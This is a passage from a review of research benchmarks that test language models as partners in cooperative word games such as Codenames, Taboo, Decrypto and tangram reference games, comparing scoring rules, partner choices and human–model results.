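Most of the models' gaps are near zero for the same reason as in the AI-AI games. GPT-5.4 played only about three cards per game, compared with about eight for Full, and made just six uncertain plays in the whole experiment. These results therefore cannot show whether GPT-5.4 inferred what Full's hints implied. It may have failed to do so, or it may have made the inference but rated the play as too risky. Only GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning provides a real test, with 56 uncertain plays. Based on the hints' literal content,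 72% of those plays were expected to fail, and 77% did, so there is no sign that the model gained anything from Full's choice of hints. Qwen3.6-A3B's positive gap is based on just 17 uncertain plays.

The last column shows more about how the models give hints. Full plays touched cards that might be playable, and with every model its plays failed much less often than expected from the hints' literal content. So the models' hints must have depended on which of Full's cards were playable, even though the models rarely took similar chances themselves.

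A limit of 30 rounds stopped most of the games before the deck ran out, so their scores are not comparable with those of full games. The model kept its list of conventions throughout each set of 50 games, so each set is effectively a single long run. Fukushima and colleagues did not check that their new version of Full behaves exactly like the original, and no people took part in this test.

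## Codenames and Taboo: clue words, penalties and the choice of guesser

Anyone who knows the rules of Hanabi can work out the literal content of a hint. A clue in the word game Codenames has almost no literal content, because no rule determines which words on the table go with a clue such as "ocean". The clue works only if the guesser makes the connections the clue giver had in mind.

In the standard game, two teams face the same 25 words. Nine words belong to the team that goes first, eight belong to the other team, seven are neutral and one is the assassin. Only the two clue givers know which words are which. On each turn, one of them says a single word and the number of words it covers, such as "ocean, 3". The guesser picks words one at a time, and may stop after the first or go one word past the number. A neutral word or an opponent's word ends the turn, and an opponent's word also counts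 for the other team. A team that picks the assassin loses immediately. Otherwise, the first team to have all its words uncovered wins.

### One board, four ways to count

Suppose a team has used five turns and still has to find WAVE, SHELL and ANCHOR. SALT is also on the table. The clue giver could say "ocean, 3" and expect the guesser to find all three words 70% of the time, and to find two and then pick SALT the other 30%. Or the clue giver could spend three turns on clues for one word each, such as "snail, 1" for SHELL. Assume these clues always work.

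| What SALT is | What counts | "Ocean, 3" | Three safe clues | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Turns to finish | 6.3 | 8 | Bold |
| Assassin | Turns to finish, with 25 for a loss | 11.7 | 8 | Safe |
| Assassin | Chance of winning if the other team is far behind | 70% | 100% | Safe |
| Assassin | Chance of winning if the other team will finish on its next turn | 70% | 0% | Bold |

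If a loss counts as 25 turns, "ocean" is worth the risk only when the chance of hitting the assassin is below 2/19, or about 10.5%. The scoring rules therefore affect whether a clue giver who always plays safe looks sensible or timid, even when the clue giver's understanding of the guesser is the same.

Some recent versions have no assassin. The small game in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) has three targets and three decoys. The clue has to cover all three targets, and the guesser chooses one, two or three words. Each right word gains a point and each wrong word loses one, so the guesser should choose any word that is more likely than not to be a target.

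In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a version of Codenames without neutral words or the assassin. The reward for a clue is the share of targets that the guesser finds minus the share of non-targets that it picks, with a further penalty for guesses that are not on the board. Boards have between two and six non-targets, so one wrong pick lowers the reward by half a point on a board with two and by a sixth of a point on a board with six. The guesser was always Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models learned to give clues that suit it, and these may not suit a person.

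### Turns, wins and broken rules

Three benchmarks for language models differ in their partners and scoring. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024) uses both a one-team game and the full game. *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames* (Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen, 2025) sets one team against a scripted opponent. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a live competition in which developers entered their own agents.

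| Benchmark | Partner | Opponent | What counts | If a player breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and colleagues, one team | The same or another AI agent | None | Turns, with 25 for a loss | The player tries again, up to ten times |
| Stephenson and colleagues, two teams | A copy | Another pair of copies | Wins | The player tries again, up to ten times |
| Hakimov and colleagues | A copy | A script that uncovers a fixed number of its own words each turn | Wins, and games completed | The game stops and lowers the model's overall score |
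| *MINDGAMES* | An agent from the competition | Agents from the competition | Wins and a skill rating | An illegal clue ends the game at once |

Stephenson and colleagues found that the ranking of two models depended on the version of the game. Each figure in the first three rows below comes from 100 one-team games in which a model played with a copy of itself.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
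|---|---|---|
| Games lost | 22% | 8% |
| Average turns in the other games | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Average turns, with 25 for a loss | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Wins in 200 two-team games against each other | 117 | 83 |

Sonnet gave clues for more words at a time, so it finished faster but hit the assassin more often. It trails Llama in the one-team game only because a loss counts as 25 turns, and it would lead if a loss counted as fewer than 19. Llama's lead of 0.8 turns could also be chance, whereas a result as lopsided as 117 to 83 would happen only about one time in 50 between equal teams.

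Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the one-team game rewards caution and the full game rewards risk. In the full game, GPT-4o won 54.9% of its games and Sonnet 53.5%, averaged over moving first and moving second. The paper describes Sonnet as the best of the four language models in the full game, but that is true only for teams that moved first.

The scripted opponent of Hakimov and colleagues makes the pace of the race an explicit setting. The script never guesses and never errs. At its fastest it uncovers two words per turn and finishes its eight words in four turns, so a model that moves first has four turns to find nine. Hakimov and colleagues also varied the number of assassins. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each model won:

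| Model | Opponent uncovers none | Opponent uncovers one per turn | Opponent uncovers two per turn | No assassins | Five assassins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 80 | 50 | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 33 | 0 | 75 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 40 | 0 | 75 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 80 | 22 | 88 | 10 |

Each condition had only ten boards, which probably explains why DeepSeek-R1 did better against an opponent that advanced than against one that stood still. The small sample is less likely to explain the larger drops. Of these four models, DeepSeek-R1 did best on boards without assassins and worst on boards with five. On one board with five assassins, o3-mini tried to cover nine words with a single clue and lost. On another board, full of abstract words, o3-mini found seven of its own nine words, but its guesser also uncovered four of the opponent's by mistake, and the script won.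 Hakimov and colleagues conclude that even the best models win only about half their games. That figure is an average over 13 kinds of board, and it would change with a faster or slower script.

In the final stage of the *MINDGAMES* competition, 339 of the 879 Codenames games (38.6%) ended early because a clue giver gave an illegal clue, one that revealed a word on the board. In the first stage the figure was 85.4%. In2AI, which led the competition's ranking of small models across three games, played 69 games of Codenames in the final stage. Other players' illegal clues ended 34 of them and its own ended four, so only 31 were played to the end. *MINDGAMES* therefore treats the Codenames ranking as reflecting both strategic skill and the ability to avoid errors. Under the rules of Stephenson and colleagues, the same clue givers would have tried again.

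### Teammates with different associations

Before language models, the best Codenames agents used word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The clue giver looks for a word close to its targets and far from the other words, and the guesser picks the words closest to the clue. If both use the same lists, the guesser repeats the clue giver's calculation.

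Stephenson and colleagues paired agents based on two common sets of word vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe, in the one-team game. They also paired four language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1) in every combination:

| Clue giver and guesser | Average turns, with 25 for a loss | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe and GloVe | 5.2 | 0% |
| Word2Vec and Word2Vec | 6.8 | 0% |
| GloVe and Word2Vec | 12.2 | 24% |
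| Word2Vec and GloVe | 12.4 | 22% |
| Language model and its copy (average of 4 pairs) | 10.5 | 15% |
| Two different language models (average of 12 pairs) | 10.9 | 17% |

The matched word-vector pairs picked no wrong words in 100 games, though some of their clues would baffle a person, such as "Perry" for "Mexico" and "berry". These agents would rank far above the language models in a self-play test but slightly below them in a cross-play test. A third agent that joined both sets of vectors played well with GloVe but needed about 11 turns with Word2Vec, so two partners may weigh the same associations differently even when one has all of the other's.

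Changing partners barely lowered the language models' performance. This supports the view of Stephenson and colleagues that language models suit a wider range of teammates, but the researchers report no results for teams that mixed language models with word-vector agents. Those teams often produced errors in preliminary tests because many of the language models' clues, such as "Hogwarts" for "school", "spell" and "lion", were missing from the word-vector agents' vocabulary. No people played either, and four language models that learned from similar text may agree with one another more than with a particular human guesser.

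An agent can also try to learn its partner's associations. The agent in *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (2024) contains several expert players, each of which can have its own language model, and works out during play which one fits its teammate best. It often does nearly as well as its best expert would have, with no advance knowledge of the teammate, but it can only choose among the experts it has. *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024) still describes uncertainty about the partner as a major unsolved problem for Codenames agents.

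### Clues that fail between people

Two people can differ in their associations as well. In an example from *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* (Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues, 2023), a clue giver says "slip" for "fall" and "drop", but the guesser thinks of a slip of paper and picks "receipt" and "check".

Codenames Duet is a version of Codenames for two people on the same side, who take turns giving clues. In Shaikh and colleagues' adaptation, each player has nine words for the partner to find and three that lose the game. They recruited 153 players through Mechanical Turk and collected 794 games, along with surveys of the players' backgrounds, personalities, and moral and political views. The pairs won 199 games and lost 595, although clue givers aimed at only 1.24 words per turn on average. Shaikh and colleagues had chosen abstract words with several meanings.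 They also kept some longer games that a player had abandoned, so some losses may not reflect a misunderstanding. A human-AI pair that won a quarter of its games on these boards would have matched the human-human pairs.

Shaikh and colleagues then trained programs to predict whether a guesser would pick the word that the clue giver intended. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect and random guessing here gets 0.50. The best program scored 0.57 without information about the players, 0.55 with only their age, country and native language, and 0.67 with their personality scores. The improvement with personality is only indirect evidence of cultural misunderstanding, since the program may have learned that some kinds of people play more carefully, whoever their partner is.

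In *Communicate to Play*, White, Pandey and Pan (2024) used the same games for a more direct test. They adjusted GloVe vectors to predict the guesses of one group of players, then checked the predictions on different people from that group. For comparison, they predicted the same guesses with vectors adjusted to players outside the group.

| Group whose guesses the program predicts | Trained on the same group | Trained on other players |
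|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 60% | 51% |
| High school or associate degree | 58% | 51% |
| United States | 61% | 56% |
| Liberal | 60% | 55% |
| Conservative | 59% | 58% |
| Under 30 | 57% | 59% |
| Over 30 | 60% | 60% |

Education made the largest difference, and age made none. Players' associations evidently vary with some parts of their background, so the "human partner" in a benchmark always comes from a particular group. A clue giver tuned to graduates may be a worse partner for people who aren't graduates.

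White and colleagues also built a clue giver based on the Rational Speech Acts model, but with a separate listener model for each group. After each guess, it updates its estimate of which group its partner belongs to. It won more games than clue givers with a single listener model, but it played with simulated guessers, so the result does not show that people would benefit.

Their work also shows that playing like a person and playing well are different goals. GloVe without adjustment found the clue givers' intended words more often than the human guessers did, and training it on human guesses often made it worse at this. A researcher who wants a human proxy should therefore prefer the trained version, even though it often finds fewer of the intended words.

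### Taboo and the clemscore

In Taboo, a player describes a target word without using it or any of several forbidden words, and a partner tries to guess it. The rules don't limit the clue's length. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes clembench, a benchmark that includes Taboo. A program called the Game Master instructs one instance of a language model to give clues and a second instance to guess, and passes messages between them. In one game, Llama 3.1 had to describe "ugly" without using "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". It described something unpleasant to look at, the second instance guessed "eyesore", and the Game Master asked for another clue.

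The Codenames benchmark of Hakimov and colleagues runs on the same software and uses the same overall score, the clemscore. It combines the percentage of games that a model plays to the end without breaking the required format with a quality score from 0 to 100 for those games:

$$\text{clemscore} = \frac{\text{average percentage played} \times \text{average quality}}{100}$$

In Codenames, quality is the percentage of completed games that the model wins, and the clemscore is quality multiplied by the share of games completed. DeepSeek-R1 completed 111 of 130 games (85.4%) and won 59 of them, for a quality of 53.2 and a clemscore of 45.4. OpenAI's o3-mini completed all 130 and won 64, so its quality and clemscore are both 49.2. It has the higher clemscore despite its lower quality because it completed every game.

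For a single game with wins and losses, the clemscore is the share of all games started that the model won. For several games, it is the average percentage played times the average quality, divided by 100. A model that plays 100% of its Taboo games with quality 80 and 60% of its Codenames games with quality 50 gets 80 × 65 / 100 = 52, whereas the average of its separate scores for the two games would be 55.

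The percentage played matters more or less to a human partner depending on which errors lowered it. Most of DeepSeek-R1's format errors in Codenames were missing a required label, such as "CLUE:", which a person would hardly notice. Qwen2-72B's most common error was guessing the clue word itself, which was not on the board and would annoy any partner. The clemscore treats a missing label and a guess of the clue word the same way.

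Schlangen and colleagues report a human quality score of 80.5 in Taboo. Across Taboo and three other games, people averaged 86.9 and o3-mini, the best model on the leaderboard at the time, averaged 82.2. The model's score came from self-play, so the comparison cannot show how well it would describe words to a person or guess a person's words.

### One guess or ten

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) exchanged descriptions between people and models, using Italian Taboo cards. In one test, eight people each described the same ten target words. Two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, then tried to guess the words from the 80 descriptions.

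| Guesses allowed | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 18.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 30.0% | 1.2% |

The two models do equally badly when allowed one guess, but with ten, Gemma succeeds on 24 descriptions and gpt-oss-20b on one. Gemma evidently got some information from the descriptions, but not enough to guess the right word first.

Candussio and colleagues measured these "guesses" by checking whether the first token of the target was among the model's one, two, three, five or ten most probable next tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, and language models give each possible next token a probability. The model was never told that a guess was wrong or given a new clue, as it would be in clembench. Even when the first token matched, the model might have completed a different word. However, gpt-oss-20b is built to reason in writing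 before it answers, and this method reads its guess immediately after the description, so its near-zero results may understate its ability.

Ten target words are also a very small sample. Gemma's 24 successes could all have come from three easy cards, and one more easy card could have raised its result to 40%. Neither model is close to the strongest available in 2026, so the figures don't show how those would perform.

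Candussio and colleagues also had people guess one another's descriptions of other cards. The guessers got 95% right when the description was spontaneous and 85% when the describer had taken time to write it. Gemma was allowed ten guesses and got 10% of the same spontaneous descriptions right and 25% of the written ones. Candussio and colleagues suggest that spontaneous describers could adjust as they went along, while the models saw only the finished text. If so, part of the gap between people and models comes from the conditions of the test.

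When the models wrote the descriptions, people identified the target from 31% of them. People got 23% right when the researchers only stated the ban on forbidden words in the prompt, and 38% right when they blocked those words as the model produced them. Candussio and colleagues think that a model told to avoid certain words becomes overcautious and vague, while a blocked model has to find a more precise paraphrase. But gpt-oss-20b also gave away the target word more often when blocked, which may account for some of the improvement.

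## Decrypto: hints a partner must understand and an opponent must not

In the board game Decrypto, an opponent hears every hint and also tries to work out what it means, whereas in Taboo and Codenames nobody can use a clue against the player who gave it. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns the game into a test for language models. This version has three players, with Alice and Bob on one team and Eve on the other.

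Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same for the whole game. Suppose they are star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn has four steps:

1. Alice draws a random code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4. There are 24 possible codes, and none comes up twice in a game.
2. Alice gives three public hints, one for each digit in order. For 2-3-4, she might say "bass" (jazz), "Zeus" (thunder) and "takeoff" (plane).
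3. Bob, who knows the keywords, and Eve, who doesn't, guess the code independently.
4. Everyone sees the code and both guesses. A wrong guess by Bob counts as a miscommunication, and a right guess by Eve counts as an interception.

Alice and Bob lose after two miscommunications or two interceptions, and win if they get through eight turns. Hints are one or two words long and must refer to a keyword's meaning, not its spelling or sound.

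Eve never sees the keywords, but after each turn she learns which digit each hint stood for. Once "Zeus" and "lightning" have both stood for 3, she can guess that "storm" also means 3. So Alice needs a hint that fits the keyword but not the earlier hints. For the code 4-1-3, Lupu and colleagues suggest "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". A plane in geometry has two dimensions, people can clone or star a project on the programming site GitHub, and AC/DC recorded the song "Thunderstruck". They chose these hints for readers who probably know some mathematics and use GitHub, and a different Bob might need different hints.

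### How the opponent changes the best hint

On the first turn, Eve has no earlier hints, so she can only guess at random. Obvious hints are safe then, but they reveal more about the keywords, which helps her on later turns. If she kept guessing at random among the unused codes, she would make two interceptions in fewer than 6% of eight-turn games, so most of the danger comes from what Alice's earlier hints have revealed.

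Lupu and colleagues describe Alice's choice by adding an opponent to the Rational Speech Acts model. The value of giving hints *u* for a code *m* is

$$U(u, m) = \beta \log P_{\text{Lit}}(m \mid u) + \varepsilon \log\big(1 - P_{\text{Eve}}(m \mid u)\big)$$

Here *P*_Lit is the chance that a literal listener who knows the keywords finds the code, and *P*_Eve is the chance that Eve does. The weights β and ε, each between 0 and 1, reflect how much a miscommunication or an interception would matter on that turn.

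Suppose it is the eighth turn. Bob would decode a set of obvious hints 95% of the time and Eve would intercept them 60% of the time. For a subtler set, the figures are 80% and 10%. If Bob's and Eve's guesses are independent, the team's chance of winning depends on its earlier mistakes:

| Earlier in the game | Obvious hints | Subtle hints |
|---|---|---|
| One miscommunication, no interceptions | 95% | 80% |
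| No miscommunications, one interception | 40% | 90% |
| One of each | 38% | 72% |

Bob can also learn from Alice's need to keep Eve from understanding her hints. "Fusion" could mean star, because of nuclear fusion, or jazz, because of the musical style. If Alice has already used "sun" and "hydrogen" for star, Eve would easily connect "fusion" with them. A careful Alice would avoid that, so Bob should lean towards jazz. To make this inference, he has to think about what Alice expects Eve to think.

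### Fire, oil and the parameter K

Lupu and colleagues also built simple players from GloVe and Word2Vec, the two sets of word vectors that Stephenson and colleagues used in Codenames. For each digit, Alice picks a hint at random from the *K* nouns closest to the keyword, out of a list of 5,696 common nouns. She skips nouns that are closer to another keyword or that she has already used. Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword. Eve averages the vectors of the earlier hints for each digit, then looks for the code that best fits those averages.

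If Alice and Bob use the same vectors, as in self-play, Bob is never wrong. With a small *K*, Alice's hints are close to the keyword and therefore to one another, which helps Eve. A larger *K* lets Alice give hints farther from the keyword, which are harder to intercept. In self-play, raising *K* therefore makes the team stronger without making Bob less accurate.

A partner with different vectors may not understand the more distant hints. With *K* = 50, a GloVe Alice can use "oil" for "fire", because "oil" is the 50th closest noun to "fire" in her vectors. In Word2Vec, "oil" isn't among the 1,000 nouns closest to "fire". A Word2Vec Bob could still guess correctly if the other three keywords were even further from "oil", but he might well choose "engine" if it were one of them. When *K* is above 128, most games between a GloVe player and a Word2Vec player end in two miscommunications. Miscommunications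 also rise with *K* when a language model plays Bob.

For their other experiments, Lupu and colleagues set *K* to 16, where the two sets of vectors largely agree. The word-vector players then worked well with each other and outperformed every language model tested in these AI-AI games, but still coordinated poorly with the language models.

The language models did about as well with other models as with copies of themselves, and the number of miscommunications depended mainly on which model played Bob. Copies could still misunderstand each other. In one game between copies of Llama 3.1-8B, Alice said "biology" for "cell", and Bob took it to mean "mother". Hayler and colleagues found that newer models also coordinate well with one another in a simple hint-guessing game, but that programs the models wrote to play it coordinated badly. In a small version of Hanabi, even the models that played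 directly scored far below agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### Wins, turns and mistakes

Eve won the vast majority of games between language models, so most teams had win rates close to zero, which made them hard to compare. Lupu and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the average number of turns a game lasts and to count miscommunications and interceptions. Game length reflects both kinds of mistake, since a team stays in the game only if its hints are clear to Bob and obscure to Eve.

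Each measure leaves something out:

| Measure | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Win rate | Whether a losing team lasted two turns or eight |
| Game length | Which kind of mistake ended the game, and whether a team that reached turn eight won or lost |
| Miscommunications and interceptions | How many turns the team had in which to make them |

All of them also depend on Eve. A team can last longer because it gives better hints or because it faces a weaker opponent.

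### Ten human games with a different decoder

To test models with human hints, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. The players saw the same instructions as the models and knew that Eve was an AI. They took turns at one computer while a researcher made sure nobody peeked or talked. The human teams won four of the ten games.

The researchers then replayed the games with the same human hints and the same guesses from Eve, but with a program in place of the human decoder. They repeated this three times for each program and averaged the results:

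| Decoder | Games won | Miscommunications in ten games | Interceptions in ten games | Average turns | Miscommunications per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, original games | 40% | 11 | 12 | 6.90 | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 16.67% | 12.67 | 11 | 6.57 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.67% | 18.67 | 7.33 | 5.53 | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 3.33% | 17.33 | 8.67 | 5.23 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3.33% | 18.67 | 7.67 | 4.70 | 40% |
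| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0% | 19.67 | 6.67 | 4.43 | 44% |
| GloVe | 0% | 20 | 5 | 3.10 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0% | 20 | 4.33 | 3.00 | 67% |
| Word2Vec | 0% | 20 | 3 | 2.70 | 74% |
| ExploreToM-8B | 0% | 20 | 3 | 2.53 | 79% |

The last column gives the number of miscommunications per turn. Claude 3.7 was much closer to the human decoders on this measure than on win rate. The other programs misread human hints at least twice as often as people did. ExploreToM-8B did worst, although it is Llama 3.1-8B with extra training on stories about what people believe.

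A raw count of interceptions can mislead. Eve made the same guesses in every replay, yet she made 11 interceptions against Claude 3.7 and only 3 against Word2Vec, because Word2Vec's games ended so quickly that she had few chances.

With only ten games, each one changes a win rate by ten percentage points. Claude 3.7's 16.67% is five wins in 30 replays, but those replays used only ten sets of human hints. Lupu and colleagues also replayed the games with the human decoders' guesses and a new Eve. When they ran Llama 3.1-70B as Eve again, the human teams' win rate went from 40% to 46.67%. They do not claim that their players represent human ability at Decrypto in general.

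The replay also favours the human decoders, because the hints were meant for them. In a live game, Alice sees each wrong guess and can adjust. If Bob missed a reference to a song, she might avoid music on the next turn. In a replay, her next hint stays the same whatever the model guesses. The results measure how well a model can read hints written for someone else, which probably understates how well it could play with a person who knew it was there. It's unclear by how much, since hints that are easier for the model might also be easier for Eve. The experiment also didn't test models giving hints to human decoders.

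The decoders ranked differently with human hints than in AI-AI games. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had been the strongest language model when playing with and against other language models. With human hints, its games were shorter than those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B, though only by about a quarter of a turn in Llama's case. The word-vector players fell much further, from the top of the AI-AI results to near the bottom.

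Lupu and colleagues' summary that language models lag behind people and simple word-vector players therefore needs qualifying. The word-vector players did better in AI-AI games, but when the hints came from people, GPT-4o survived more than two turns longer than the word-vector player GloVe. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the summary without this qualification. The 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* limits the comparison to "key game metrics".

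Replacing Eve also changed the results, though no people played that role. According to the paper's table, the human teams would have won only 20% of their games against DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 or GloVe, but its text gives 33% against the strongest interceptors. DeepSeek-R1 made 15 interceptions and GloVe made nine, even though the teams' win rate in the table is the same against both.

### Hints that are too obvious

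Human teams thus survived more often than most pairs of language models, which suggests that the models' biggest weakness was giving hints. Their hints for a keyword were often near-synonyms. In one game, Alice, played by Llama 3.1-8B, hinted at "house" with "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence", and then with "shelter". Eve could connect these hints without knowing the exact keyword.

Lupu and colleagues tested whether models consider Eve's position by asking the model playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. All the models they report except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would find the code on nearly every turn, but she did so on only about 52% of turns. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve can only guess at random.

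The predictions alone are weaker evidence than they seem. A model has to name one code, so if the right code is Eve's most likely guess, naming it is the best prediction even when she will often guess wrong. Llama 3.1-70B's predictions were less accurate than those of the other models. The models' written reasoning is more convincing. On one first turn, Claude 3.7 listed the four keywords among the things Eve knew. OpenAI's o1 expected Eve to link the hints to the right digits even after the researchers added a reminder that she did not know the keywords. And if a model really expected an interception, it should have given different hints.

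### What the 625 prompts covered

A model might also play badly because of how the researchers worded its instructions. To check this, Lupu and colleagues wrote five versions of each part of the instructions for Alice and Bob, covering the rules, the roles and the request for a move. They combined these into 625 prompt set-ups and ran 96 games with each, or 60,000 games per model. The wording had little effect on average game length, and model size mattered much more.

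The test covered only Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-70B, in games without people. It is good evidence that those two models' scores do not depend on one lucky or unlucky phrasing. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning models such as Claude 3.7, or about how well a model decodes human hints.

The test also doesn't rule out that advice on strategy would help. Lupu and colleagues treat the prompt as part of the game when they test general-purpose models, and put players with specially designed prompts in a separate category. Their standard prompt for Alice includes a worked example that could even encourage poor play. In it, Alice already used "heat" as a hint for "fire" and chooses "flame" next, without considering what Eve might infer. A published answer from Llama 3.1-70B begins its reasoning with the same sentence as the example, so the model may have copied the approach too.

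### A related test of newer models

The Decrypto scores date from 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) still cited the original finding in November 2026. The closest newer evidence comes from *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026), which uses a simpler game based on the party game The Chameleon.

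A model sees a category, a list of 10 to 12 words and the secret word among them, and writes one short message. An ally who knows the secret has to pick that message out from five decoys. An opponent who sees only the list and the message has to find the secret. If the secret is "hat", "rabbit" is a good message, because the ally will think of a magician's hat but the opponent may not. Three language models simulate both listeners. For each message, the score is

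$$\text{score} = \text{utility} \times (1 - \text{leakage})$$

where utility measures the ally's success and leakage the opponent's, both adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero. The averages, as percentages, were:

| Source of the message | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| A synonym for the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
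| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 helped the ally almost as much as people did but gave the secret away about twice as often. Its hints resemble the obvious ones in Decrypto, but the instructions may have caused much of this. Models were told to hint strongly at the secret without revealing it directly, and to avoid messages that fit many of the other words. Their prompt did not mention an opponent who would try to infer the secret. Avsian and Heck asked people to show that they knew the secret without revealing it too directly. People also had to use a single word, while models could use up to five.

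Scores also rose when Avsian and Heck had each model write a first message and then base a second one on it. Qwen3-235B's score went from 26 to 34 and Gemma's from 35 to 41, but GPT-5.4 gained less than two points.

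## Tangrams and baskets: whether people and models settle on shared descriptions

In Decrypto, Alice has to avoid repeating herself because Eve remembers her earlier hints. A repeated reference game has no opponent and uses the same pictures again and again, so partners can reuse a description that worked and shorten it. Psychologists have used the game for decades to watch pairs of people do this, and researchers now use it to test whether a person and a language model do the same.

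*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) used tangrams, flat figures that look vaguely like people and are built from simple geometric shapes. One partner, the director, described the figures one by one, and the other, the matcher, arranged a second set in the same order. They then repeated the task with the same figures. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the partners produce each description together. The director offers a phrase, and the two correct, extend or replace it until both accept it, while trying to keep their combined effort low.

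One pair in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, went from 54 words and six turns for a figure on the first trial to 11 words and two turns by the third, and four words and two turns by the sixth. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark in 1996 called the agreement behind such a short description a "conceptual pact", and it is specific to the pair that made it. One pair may call a figure "the skater" while another calls it "the dancer", and both names work.

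### Accuracy, length and overlap

Researchers usually track three measures from round to round. Accuracy is the share of pictures the matcher identifies correctly. Length is the number of words in either the director's description or the whole conversation. Overlap is how much a description repeats the words the pair last used for the same picture. When people play, accuracy and overlap rise and length falls.

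Overlap depends on the formula. Jones and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, which divides by the distinct words in both descriptions together. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, leave out function words such as "the" and divide by the length of the newer description only. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text.)

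$$\text{relative overlap} = \frac{\text{content words shared with the last description}}{\text{content words in the new description}}$$

Suppose a director first says "the tall oval basket with brown handles", and consider two ways of describing the same basket in the next round:

| Next description | Jaccard similarity | Relative overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "brown handles" | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
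| "the tall oval basket with dark handles" | 6/8 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The first director has done what people typically do in this game, yet gets the lower Jaccard score. A pair that drops half the words in its description and keeps the rest has a Jaccard score of only about 0.5. The two formulas mostly agreed in Zeng and colleagues' data, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The choice of formula matters more when one kind of pair shortens its descriptions and another does not.

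### Tangrams with GPT-5

Jones and colleagues had pairs describe ten tangrams to each other over 50 rounds, in five blocks that each included every figure once. In each round, the director sent one message, the matcher chose from the grid of ten, and both then saw the choice and the right answer. Partners swapped roles after each round. In the first experiment, 109 undergraduates finished the game with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5. Those paired with GPT-5 first waited a random amount of time, as if the website were looking for a partner. In the AI-AI pairs, GPT-5 played a copy of itself.

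| Pairs | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per message, first and last block | Overlap, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | 81% | 93% | 20 and 6 | 0.23 and 0.43 |
| AI-AI | 56% | 99% | 58 and 56 | Highest throughout, about twice the human figure at the end |
| Human-AI | 54% | About 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 and 0.30 |

Random guessing would give 10%, so even the mixed pairs understood a good deal. They also gained about 16 points, compared with 12 for the human pairs, but they started much lower and never caught up. That description is more exact than saying, as Jones and colleagues do, that mixed pairs failed to form conventions.

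In the first block, two copies of GPT-5 misunderstood each other almost half the time, so a description that one copy wrote did not automatically make sense to the other. Jones and colleagues take the rapid rise in scores that followed as evidence of real conventions. But the matcher could have earned the same scores more simply, by matching text. It learned the right answer after every round, and the descriptions hardly changed, so it could look for the earlier description with nearly the same words and choose the figure that had gone with it. Jones and colleagues note that the model's design may allow it to recall earlier text without error. Such a code is still a convention, but it works only with a partner who repeats long descriptions closely, which people do not do.

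GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort the descriptions into analogies ("the ice skater"), geometry (triangles and diamonds) and mixtures of the two:

| Pairs | Analogy | Geometry | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | 68% | 12% | 13% |
| Human-AI | 24% | 23% | 52% |
| AI-AI | 5% | 38% | 57% |

In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name but GPT-5 kept using its own description. GPT-5 also seemed not to learn from its successes with people. In every other combination of director and matcher, a description resembled the previous one more closely if the previous one had worked. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, there was no significant difference (*p* = 0.307). People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, so there was less pressure to use short names.

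### A prompt that fixed the length

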